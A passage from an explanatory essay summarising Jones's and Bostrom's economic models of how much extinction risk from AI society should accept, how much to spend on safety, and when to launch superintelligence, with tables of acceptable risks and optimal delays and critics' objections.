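At a risk of 2% a year, the cost is 12% from the start, so society should never use the AI at any of these values of η. Jones admits that both risk figures are made up. The discount rate and population size don't affect the model's result, because they multiply the costs and benefits by the same amount.

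η matters so much because a person's utility from consumption has a ceiling when η is above 1. With η at 2, if an average American life today has a utility of 6 and death counts as 0, the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth would improve that life by only a sixth. This ceiling applies to each person, unlike the cap on total value that Wilkinson criticises, so more people or longer lives can still increase the total without limit.

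In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a single risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Society should accept a risk of up to:

| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
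| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives have such a large effect because they don't run into the ceiling on the value of consumption.

Greater concern for the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. With η at 2, Jones lowers the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1% to −0.45%. If the AI doesn't affect death rates, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. But if the AI halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. The effective discount rate, which includes deaths, is 0.55% without the AI and 0.05% with it. A constant flow of utility is therefore worth 11 times as much with the AI, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a chance of survival as low as about one in 11.

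That is a poor argument for using the AI soon, because the model compares using it now only with never using it. Jones points out that waiting may be better if safety research can reduce the risk. A planner who cares equally about every generation loses little by waiting.

The case for spending money on safety is less sensitive to these choices. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's national income per head. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this reasoning justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

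### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also leaves future generations out, but reaches a conclusion more favourable to taking risks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

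(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence extended life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

But society can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Each year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe but costs the lives of people who die in the meantime. The forum version of Bostrom's paper gives these best delays:

| Initial risk, and how much of it safety work removes each year | No discounting | δ = 3% | δ = 3%, life after launch twice as good |
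|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% risk, 1% a year | None | 29 years | None |
| 50% risk, 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 80% risk, 1% a year | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |

Impatience favours delaying the launch here because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life, which are far off, while the risk of dying at launch is near. If life after launch would be much better, impatience can instead favour launching earlier, because people also want the improvement sooner.

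Bostrom's models don't include η, because they measure years of life instead of consumption. They do allow each extra year to be worth less than the last. If this decline is moderate, the delays in the last column become 1.1, 4.4, 3.6 and 32 years.

Other versions of the model assume that safety research progresses fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but haven't fully deployed it. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. But a pause could last too long. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may postpone the launch again, even if nobody's preferences change. Constantine and Patience's household kept taking its 10 units for a similar reason.

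In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Other critics pointed out that Bostrom's first calculation would also favour killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. Jones's models have the same limitation, because they treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people.

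Leaving out future people matters even more. Suppose the initial risk is 1% and a year of safety work would remove nine tenths of it. In Bostrom's basic model, it is better to launch at once, because about 2.5% of people would die during that year. But if a successful launch would give humanity another million years at its present size, reducing the risk by 0.9 percentage points is worth 9,000 years of human existence. A planner who counts everyone equally should then wait, unless the delay exposes humanity to a comparable risk from something else. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this view can justify very long delays, and he has left the full analysis from that perspective to future work.
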